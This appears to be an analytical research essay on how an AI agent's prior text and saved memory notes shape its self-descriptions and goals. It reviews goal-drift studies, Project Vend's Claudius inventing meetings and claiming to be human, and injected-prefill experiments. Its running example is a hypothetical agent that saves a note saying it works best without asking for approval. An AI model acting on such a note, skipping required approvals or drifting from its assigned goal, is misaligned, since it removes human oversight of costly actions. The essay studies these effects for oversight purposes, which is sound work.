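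Pushing a model along this axis changes its description of itself. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activity away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. The prompt was the same both times, so a shift in a model's character can make it get plain facts about itself wrong even when there is no earlier false statement to copy.

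The researchers tested which conversations cause such shifts by having another model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The three models stayed near their default character when they helped with code or writing, but moved far from it when the user was in emotional difficulty or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. Messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings moved it away from the default, while requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept it close.

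The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position during its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

This is the best evidence that the user and the topic can outweigh a model's own earlier text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that text. The simulated users were replying to the model, so a message such as "You're still hedging" depended on what the model had just written. The analysis also used only the user's message as a predictor, so it can't show how much the model's previous position would have added to the prediction. Some of the variation was also between topics, and a single message is usually enough to tell a coding session from a conversation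 about grief.

The researchers also tested a remedy that leaves the history unchanged. Whenever Qwen's or Llama's activity along the axis fell below a typical value, they raised it to that value. This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful role, without lowering scores on tests of ability. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models don't have.

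### Opinions after talking, reading and writing

Even text written by other people can shift a model's stated views. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side, and that GPT-5's shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions. In tasks where each choice of tool implied a belief, the models' choices shifted in line with their stated beliefs.

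The discussion included GPT-5's own replies, but the larger figure doesn't show that they added to the shift. The two results come from different models and subjects, and the discussion also included the other side's arguments. Measuring the replies' effect would require keeping those arguments and removing or replacing the replies.

*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of the model's own text. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its stated attitude to him changed substantially afterwards. Both groups of essays were about Putin, so the topic can't explain the difference between them in attitude. But the requests also differed, and a model asked to praise someone may infer that the user wants praise.

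The shift was also larger when GPT-4o appeared to have a choice about which essay to write. Psychologists have found that people, too, change their attitudes more when they believe they chose their side freely. If the model were only continuing the essay's argument, an apparent choice should make little difference, unless it also changed the essay. The result suggests that the model's answer depends partly on how the conversation presents its earlier text. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment showed a similar effect, in which a model's bias towards an answer disappeared when the answer was credited to another model.

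### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic's report on the model's behaviour in tests, describes conversations between two copies of the model, with no human user and only a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Later they thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to the theme of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation.

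Jake Eaton, who interviewed Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic for *Claude Finds God*, said this was apparently "some sort of feedback loop". For example, if each message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the text would be about twice as effusive after seven turns and 17 times as effusive after 30. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually once they had discussed consciousness and gratitude but before they reached the spiritual stage.

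The first messages raised the subject of AI experience before there was any history to continue, so the model's training and the open-ended prompt must explain why the subject came up. Feedback is a plausible explanation for the later escalation, since almost everything in the context came from the same model. But the length of the conversation or the lack of a task could also explain it, and no condition tested the effect of feedback by replacing the earlier messages with calmer ones of the same length.

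Giving Claude a specific job or role made the pattern less common. In automated safety tests that did this, Claude still reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one interaction, an auditor tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and the conversation went from plans for a criminal network to Buddhist phrases. Anthropic observed no other comparable state.

When the researchers explained the setup to Claude Opus 4 and showed it transcripts of the conversations, it responded with wonder and concluded that such interactions should continue, even though it was reading them as an outside commentator. This might reflect a lasting tendency from training, but the effusive text was also back in its context and could have influenced its response.

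Later models may have more stable views of themselves. *Model Welfare Assessment*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model had the most stable and coherent view of itself of any Anthropic had trained. However, a stable self-description may not be accurate. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 responds to questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them. A trained answer could stay the same throughout a long conversation and reveal nothing about the model's inner states.

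### The shopkeeper that claimed to be a person

The best-known case of an agent misdescribing itself comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, set prices, send emails within the experiment, chat with customers on Slack, and keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. Its instructions explicitly described it as a digital agent.

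On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, the company that handled the physical work. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, and then began to write as though it were human.

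The next morning, Claudius told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

Eventually Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. According to the notes, someone at the meeting told Claudius that it had been modified as a joke to believe it was a person. Claudius gave the employees this explanation and then stopped claiming to be human.

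The notes are known to have played a part only in Claudius's recovery. Anthropic doesn't report that a false note started the episode or kept it going overnight. The note about the invented meeting appeared after Claudius had already claimed to be a person. Though false, it gave Claudius a reason to stop making that claim, and Claudius went back to describing itself accurately.

The sequence looks like self-conditioning, since an invented conversation led to an invented visit in person, which would require a body. But the employees' objections also drew Claudius into defending its claims, and the context was very long. Parts of the setup were also misleading, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode. With one run and no comparison, nobody can tell which of these factors mattered.

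### Agents that inherit another agent's goal

Several experiments have deliberately changed an agent's history, though to study its goals rather than its self-descriptions. They use a simulated investment fund from *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), in which all the agents drifted from their assigned goal under pressure. For example, the system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urge it to protect the environment. The drift score ranges from 0, when the whole budget is in stocks that serve the assigned goal, to 1, when it is all in stocks that work against it.

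*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models showed essentially no drift from the profit goal over 30 steps of such pressure. The researchers then had these models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted during its first 30 steps, and continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (with thinking turned off) continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

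The newer models had kept to their goal over 30 steps of their own, so the length of the history and the original pressure can't explain the drift by themselves. Something in the inherited history must have caused it. But that history contained more than GPT-4o-mini's words. The simulation sends praise when an agent drifts, so the users' messages had changed too. The new agent also inherited a portfolio of the wrong stocks, and its score stayed high until it sold them.

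An agent can describe its goal correctly while its behaviour still follows the history. The thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the correct goal after taking over but failed to pursue it fully. In a related test, models put new money into the right stocks but left the old investments in place.

The models that took over from GPT-4o-mini were continuing text they hadn't written. In another test, each model continued from its own history. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude with thinking did much better, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

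Menon and colleagues had expected models to drift more when they read their own messages. This test can't confirm that, because they didn't repeat it with another model's history and the stakeholders' messages in the second phase also favoured profit. In a different simulation, where agents ranked hospital patients, most models recovered fully from an inherited history, so the effect of such a history evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

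### Identity files and memory notes

Some agents carry descriptions of themselves from one session to the next. OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, keeps them in a file called SOUL.md. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the file describes the agent's personality, values and communication style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. If the agent can also edit the file, what it writes about itself in one session becomes part of its instructions in later ones.

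An agent's description of its own behavior can become true because the agent wrote it down. An agent that writes "I give short, decisive answers" into its file will probably give shorter answers in the next session. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) compares the file to a constitution for this reason. A false statement of fact doesn't become true this way. An agent with no email tool still can't send email after writing that it can.

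Other software may rely on an agent's old description after the file that describes it has changed. *SemaClaw* (2026) gives the example of an agent registered as a code reviewer whose file has drifted towards describing a general assistant. The program that assigns work still finds the agent under the name "code-reviewer" and sends it code to review. The system has no way to detect the change.

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) recorded how agents edit such descriptions. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where agents die if they run out of water. Each agent had a fixed original profile and an editable copy, which listed the agent's values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The software periodically showed each agent both profiles and a selection of its memories, and the agent could then revise the copy.

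Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, and 27 of these (24%) concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another, Hale, rewrote its profile five times without completing a trade and ended by describing itself as capable of self-deception. The instructions never mentioned self-deception, but they asked the agent to compare its two profiles and decide whether it had changed, which encourages such admissions.

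The developers' settings clearly affected how often agents revised their profiles. In a second study, agents reflected once the importance scores of their new memories added up to a set threshold. Five of 25 agents made a revision at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150. The content of the revisions is harder to explain. Ng and colleagues list the scarcity of water, the comparison of profiles, the desert story and the model's training as possible causes, but they had no control condition to separate them.

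The agents wrote their own memories and revisions, so the text was on-policy, but no agent received someone else's for comparison. The researchers also didn't test whether a new boundary changed what the agent did. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) similarly shows an agent's description of itself moving away from its starting version over repeated rounds, but that trend alone isn't enough to establish the cause.

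Tallam tested the effect of restoring an agent's identity file without changing its memory. The original file contained instructions for GPT-4.1 mini to be careful and open about uncertainty, and an edited version contained instructions to be concise and decisive. While the edited file was in use, the agent interacted with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose which interactions to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original file and gave the agent five tasks, such as deciding whether to pay a suspicious invoice or release an urgent software fix. A second model scored how decisive the answers were.

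| Identity file and memory | Decisive style | Match with the current file |
|---|---|---|
| Original file, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original file restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit had raised the score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the file was restored. The file again described the agent as a careful reasoner, but the agent's answers no longer matched that description, so anyone who checked only the file would have missed the change.

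The memory kept the effect going, but this may have been because it recorded what the users wanted, not because the agent had written it. A stored note that users prefer quick, confident answers is a reason to give such answers, whoever wrote the note. Isolating the effect of the agent's own text would require an agent that met the same users under the original file, and another that read the same preferences in someone else's words. The experiment included neither, and it covered only five tasks.

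A follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 measured how far the meaning of the answers moved from those given under the original file. After the file was restored, about 80% of that distance remained. But the memory consisted of 50 general technical questions and answers that the agents hadn't written, so this isn't evidence of self-conditioning. The entries were short, and the agents' answers became shorter too. Tallam notes that any added text might have shifted the answers.

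### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies inserted false self-descriptions into an agent's history at controlled rates, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong totals. Menon and colleagues changed the history, but they changed more than the agent's own words, and they measured its goals rather than its self-descriptions. Armstrong changed one word in a model's earlier answer, which isolates the effect of the model's own text far better, but those answers were opinions on general topics, not descriptions of the model.

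The running-total design would need almost no changes to test how an agent describes plain facts about itself. An experimenter could take a 50-turn conversation with an agent that can open spreadsheets and plant the statement "I can't open spreadsheets" in none, a few or many of its replies, keeping the user's messages and the conversation's length the same. At the end, the experimenter would ask the agent what it can do and also give it a spreadsheet to open, because it might deny the ability and then use it anyway.

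Placing the same statement in a user turn would show whether it matters that the agent appears to have written it. This comparison is more important here than with sums, because the agent can always redo an addition, whereas its earlier statement about itself can be good evidence. An agent that tried and failed to open spreadsheets, then wrote that it couldn't open them, would be right to rely on that statement later.

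The design could extend to predictions and values, which researchers could partly check against the agent's later choices. For reports of inner states, it could show that planting "I enjoyed this" in the agent's earlier text makes the agent more likely to report enjoyment again, but not whether either report was true.

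## Whether the remedies would work on self-descriptions

Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices saves the note "I work best when I do not stop to ask for approval" to its memory. It reads the note at the start of every later session, asks for approval less often and finishes more tasks without interruption, which gives it a reason to write more notes like it. A developer could try all the same remedies on this agent that researchers have tried on arithmetic and code.

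### What the note could mean

The note could be any of the four kinds of self-description, and each reading needs different evidence.

| Reading of the note | What could check it |
|---|---|
| In past tasks, I did better when I didn't ask. | Logs of those tasks |
| In future tasks, I will do better if I don't ask. | Trials with and without approval steps |
| I care more about finishing work than about supervision. | The agent's choices, in part |
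| I find interruptions unpleasant. | No accepted test |

The note is also an argument for less supervision. Even if the agent does finish more tasks without asking for approval, that doesn't mean it should stop asking. A company may require approval for payments because a rare mistake would be costly, or because a manager wants to make the decision.

### Asking without the note

A developer can open a new session that doesn't load the note and ask the agent how it works best. If it now answers that it prefers to check with people before important steps, something in the old context probably changed its earlier answer. The new answer shows what the model says without the note, but it is only weak evidence that this self-description is the true one.

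A model's self-description in a new session comes from its training and the operator's instructions. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well such self-descriptions predict behaviour. They ran 12 model versions through nine evaluations, one of which measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each subject when the user objects. Each model also predicted its own rates. When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

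The models gave much the same answers when asked again, so random variation doesn't explain the failure. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to an objection, whatever the subject. A developer who asked it in many new sessions would get nearly the same answer each time and learn nothing about when it actually gives in.

Most of what the models said about themselves seems to have been general knowledge about AI assistants. When they could read the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when they answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent, given the same description.

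If an agent says in a new session that it always seeks approval, it may therefore be describing what people expect of a good assistant. On questions about its values or inner states, the new session only adds another report of the same kind, with no evidence for choosing between the two reports.

Clearing all of the agent's memory also deletes the notes that are true. If the agent paid a supplier twice in March and saved a note about it, the note may be its only way of knowing. After a reset, it might tell an auditor that it had never made a duplicate payment.

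If the software reloads the approval note at the start of the next session, the reset removes the conversation but keeps the sentence that worried the developer. In Tallam's experiment, about two thirds of a change in an agent's style remained after its identity file was restored, because its memory stayed in place. Tallam concludes that people should time their reviews by the deepest part of the agent that is still changing, not by the file that is easiest to read.

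### Checking the note against records and trials

An external critic can look for evidence outside the conversation, such as logs that would confirm or contradict the claim about the past, provided the agent can't edit them. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that inspects records of its own runs. When asked how it could observe itself, the agent listed possible improvements but said it was not asking for the power to modify those records, because that would make it less trustworthy. That answer is also a self-description, so the software still has to prevent the agent from editing the records.

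Accurate logs can also make a wrong note look right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent completed 190 of 200 tasks correctly (95%) when it didn't ask for approval and 35 of 50 (70%) when it did. The agent may have asked mainly about difficult invoices. If it would have got only half of those 50 tasks right without asking, the approvals helped, and the note has the effect backwards.

The developer can settle this by requiring approval on a random half of a set of similar tasks and comparing the results. The developer also has to decide what "best" means, since an agent that never waits for approval will probably be faster even if it makes more wrong payments.

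The developer can separately test whether the note changes the agent's behaviour by removing it and running the same tasks again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated tests of this kind. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. The names had misled Gemma, and finding this out did not require asking it for an explanation. A complete investigation cost about one or two dollars.

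### Whether models know themselves better than others do

If models had special knowledge of their own tendencies, a developer who relied on an outside critic would lose the benefit of that knowledge. There is conflicting evidence on whether models have it.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a small advantage for self-knowledge. In one of their tasks, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar patient, with and without reading the explanation. If A is their accuracy with the explanation and B their accuracy without it, the gain is

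(A − B) / (1 − B)

For example, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. The gains for 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger, so explanations from the other models supplied roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Even the Gemma 3 models, which had no separate reasoning to draw on, showed this advantage for their own explanations. Mayne and colleagues took the comparison from Binder and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models had predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data.

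Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every model that read them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders of the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men.

Other studies found no sign that models have special access to their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' stated judgments about language with the probabilities they assigned to the words, and found no clear evidence of introspection about grammar. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models' predictions correlated on average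 at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

Part of the conflict may come from what the models had to describe. Mayne and colleagues had models explain a decision about a particular case, whereas Blandfort and Pawar had them predict rates over many cases. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's response to one prompt is present in the computation that produces it, while a rate over many situations can't be found in any single computation. This difference doesn't explain Karvonen and colleagues' result, which also concerned particular cases, though they tested only two small models.

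The note about approval describes a tendency over many tasks, so Blandfort and Pawar's results are the most relevant to it. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4, given a record of other models' behaviour, predicted that behaviour better than the models themselves did from the same record, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. But on the two evaluations of how agents follow policies, no prediction method exceeded 0.38. Whether an agent asks for approval is behaviour of this kind, so the developer will learn more from a trial than from any model's forecast.

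An external critic can compare the agent's choices with its stated values, though the result will be open to argument. To judge the agent's inner states, the critic has only the text that everyone else can read. Tools that read a model's activations don't yet solve this problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three such tools, and none helped it predict whether an edit to the prompt would change another model's behaviour. That test concerned the causes of behaviour, which experimenters can check, whereas nobody can check a tool's output on whether the agent dislikes interruptions.

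Agreement among several critics would add little on this point, because different models often share errors and have probably learned from much of the same text about what AI systems are like.

### Presenting the note as someone else's

A developer could also leave the note in the context but label it as coming from a user or another agent. In Chen, Su and colleagues' experiments, models readily rejected a false sum in a memory block unless the prompt told them to trust the memory. The researchers tested only claims with a right answer and left free-form reasoning to future work, so their results don't show whether an agent would question the relabeled note.

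There is good reason for caution, because the agent can't check a note about how it works best by recomputing it, as it could with a sum. It can only judge whether the note sounds plausible and fits the way it would normally describe itself, so it could reject a true note as easily as a false one.

Relabeling also assumes that the label determines whether the model treats the words as its own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Claude models use other evidence too. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its reply to be a random word, such as "bread". When he asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say the word, the model typically said it was an accident, even though the word appeared in the model's own turn.

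Lindsey then added a pattern associated with the planted word to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and in some cases it invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the same pattern after the planted word did not have this effect. The model seems to have checked the word against earlier activations that represented what it was about to say, which Lindsey had altered. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

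G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, obtained a similar result with the open model Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and had it report afterwards whether someone else had written the opening. It usually reported correctly that someone else had. They then replaced the model's stored internal representation of the user's request with one from a request to describe haggis, without changing the visible text.

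The researchers did this for five subjects, including food and sport. Before the swap, the probability that the model reported a planted opening was between 56% and 99%. Afterwards it was 16% for one subject and below 1% for the other four. The swap worked even when they made it after the answer, just before the verdict. This suggests that the model compares its words with its earlier intention only when it has to report on them.

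When an agent reads a note it saved to a text file in an earlier session, it has the words but not the activations from when it wrote them, so it can't check the note against its earlier intention in this way. This is an inference from how the software works, since neither study tested saved notes.

### Doubts about introspection

Critics question whether experiments that alter activations show introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined another of Lindsey's tests, in which a model reports whether someone has inserted a "thought" into its activations. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported an insertion in those trials too, so they may have detected only that something was unusual. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) adds that altered activations can make a model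 more likely to say yes, whatever it has detected.

Macar, Yang and colleagues report more favourable results in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The models they tested detected inserted thoughts at moderate rates under diverse prompts, with no false alarms.

The planted-word experiment is less vulnerable to these objections. Lindsey ran control trials with the pattern for an unrelated word, and counted only the drop in disowning beyond what those trials produced. A general inclination to say yes would have affected the controls too. G. and Lindsey also found that their effect did not pass through the model's internal measure of surprise, which is evidence against the idea that Llama merely noticed an unlikely word.

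Singh and colleagues, however, set the stricter condition that a model must represent its own states as states, not just use them. They argue that correct reports alone can't establish this. The planted-word results show that earlier activity affects what a model accepts as its own, but not that a model can tell whether it works best without approval.

### Preferences planted in an earlier turn

A stated preference is more like the approval note than a random word is. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions, such as whether they would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then planted an earlier reply that argued for the opposite choice, and the user asked for a final answer.

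Whether a model recognised the planted text had little to do with whether it resisted it. In 28% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the planted choice but still took the reply for its own. In 4%, it recognised that the reply was not its own but went along with it. Across eight models and three ways of planting text, the correlation between recognition and resistance was only 0.08. A style mismatch mainly affected recognition, while resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference.

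Models also rarely brought up altered turns unprompted. In a separate test, the researchers asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked that a turn was not theirs.

If saved notes work in the same way, an agent trained to seek approval may disregard the note no matter who is said to have written it. The agent would probably not question a note that agrees with its training, even if the note were false. Telling the agent that someone else wrote the note might then change what it says about the author but not how it behaves.

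### False labels and provenance marks

Relabeling an agent's own note as another agent's gives the agent false information about its past, which it may repeat to users. Relabeling would do more harm if the note recorded a commitment, because an agent that has promised a supplier a refund needs to know that it made the promise. If the agent later finds the original note in its logs, it has a reason to doubt every other label, including the true ones.

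When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warned models in advance that someone might have planted text in their turns, the models detected more of the planted text but also classified more of their own text as not theirs. An agent that learns to discount its record could similarly discard accurate memories along with false ones.

The honest alternative is to keep the true author and add the date and circumstances. The approval note might be labeled "Written by this agent on 6 March, running on an earlier model, after 40 invoices under €500. The user was in a hurry. Nobody has tested this claim." The label gives the agent specific reasons to doubt the note. Forty small invoices are weak evidence of how it would handle a large one, and the newer model may not behave like the old one.

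*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists provenance, the origin of an agent's stored memory, as an open problem. It also warns that hostile text saved to memory can redirect an agent long afterwards. A label giving a memory's date and author therefore protects the agent only if the software writes it. Otherwise, anyone who can plant a note could also fake its label.

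An agent's memory could store the evidence for a note separately from the note itself. *Synergy* (2026) describes an agent that stores facts about its persona, its user and their relationship separately from its accumulated experience. In such a system, the approval note could link to the 40 tasks it is based on, so that a reviewer could read them.

We can still only infer how well such marks work. Stating an author's name barely changed models' ratings in Satla and Nagaraj's large experiment, so most of any effect would have to come from the circumstances stated in the mark. The wording also needs care, because labeling a note "verified" might act like an instruction to trust it. A description of what someone tested, and on which tasks, would give the agent something to check.

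### When a self-description should change

A developer could avoid these problems by never letting the agent revise its description of itself. But an agent can't learn from training which tools it will have or how its users work. After hundreds of tasks, it may have learned that the managers at its company answer within a minute and often catch errors in large payments. A description that includes this is more useful than the one the agent started with.

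There is also no particular reason to think the original description is accurate, because models' default answers about themselves are so generic and flattering. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that an agent able to look up a record of its own behaviour could describe itself accurately without introspection.

This argument supports changes that follow the record, but an agent can also revise its description because a user flattered it or because it drew the wrong conclusion from one bad afternoon. Ng and colleagues kept the original profile beside the current one in their desert simulation. Comparing the two shows how much the description has changed, but not whether it has become more accurate.

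*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking an agent's memory against a trusted ledger. The software converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then uses the distance between the lists to estimate how far the memory has drifted. This could catch a summary that gradually exaggerates a user's preference. It works less well for the approval note because "I work best when I ask" and "I work best when I do not ask" share nearly all their words, so their lists may be close together even though they recommend opposite actions. A ledger of facts also doesn't specify what the agent should value.

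Even a good check of a self-description can go out of date, because the description may change the behaviour it describes. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. Since a note can also change behaviour, someone who tests an agent before it reads the note should test it again afterwards.

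### An experiment on notes

No known study varies a note's content, role label, stated author and surrounding history together, though one may exist. Tallam's experiment comes closest, but it did not vary the role label or the stated author.

A fuller experiment could use an agent that pays invoices in a simulated company whose rules require approval for only some payments.

| Factor | Versions |
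|---|---|
| Content of the note | Works best without asking; works best when it asks; a neutral sentence about formatting |
| Role label | Model's own turn; user message; tool output |
| Stated author | This agent; another agent; no author named |
| History | Earlier conversation kept; conversation cleared and the note reloaded |

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations, and the experimenters would add runs with no note. In each run, they would record whether the agent sought approval when the rules required it, and how often it asked when they didn't. They would ask a separate copy of the session "How do you handle approvals?", because answering could change what the agent does next. They could ask another copy the same question about capable AI agents in general. If both answers shifted equally, the note would have changed the model's picture of AI agents in general, not just of itself.

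To measure the effect of the stated author, let D be the difference in the rate of skipped approvals between the two opposing notes. Then

author effect = D(this agent) − D(another agent)

Suppose an agent skips 60% of required approvals after the note against asking and 20% after the note in favour, when the notes are credited to the agent itself. When they are credited to another agent, the figures are 50% and 30%. D is then 40 points with the notes credited to the agent itself and 20 points with them credited to another agent, so the author effect is 20 points. The other 20 of the 40 points come from what the notes say.

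Detecting such an effect takes many runs because the effect depends on four measured rates. If each rate is near 50% and comes from 100 runs with one required approval each, the standard error of the author effect is about 10 points. With 400 runs per rate, it falls to about 5 points. If the rates are averaged over the role labels and histories, 67 runs per combination would be enough, or about 3,600 in all.

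The experimenters can do this without lying to the agent about who wrote the note. Two copies of the model could each save the same sentence, and each could later read either its own file or the other's. The wording would be identical, and each file's stated author would be correct. The experimenters should also inspect the raw text that reaches the model, because Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that hidden formatting tags left by their software had helped Claude Opus 4.5 identify foreign turns. Notes written on request may also influence an agent less than notes it writes unprompted after real work, and checking this would need a separate test.

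These comparisons don't show whether the note is true. Testing that would still take a trial with approval on a random half of the tasks. After reading the note, an agent might ask less often and make more wrong payments as a result. The note would then have changed the agent's behaviour even though it was false.
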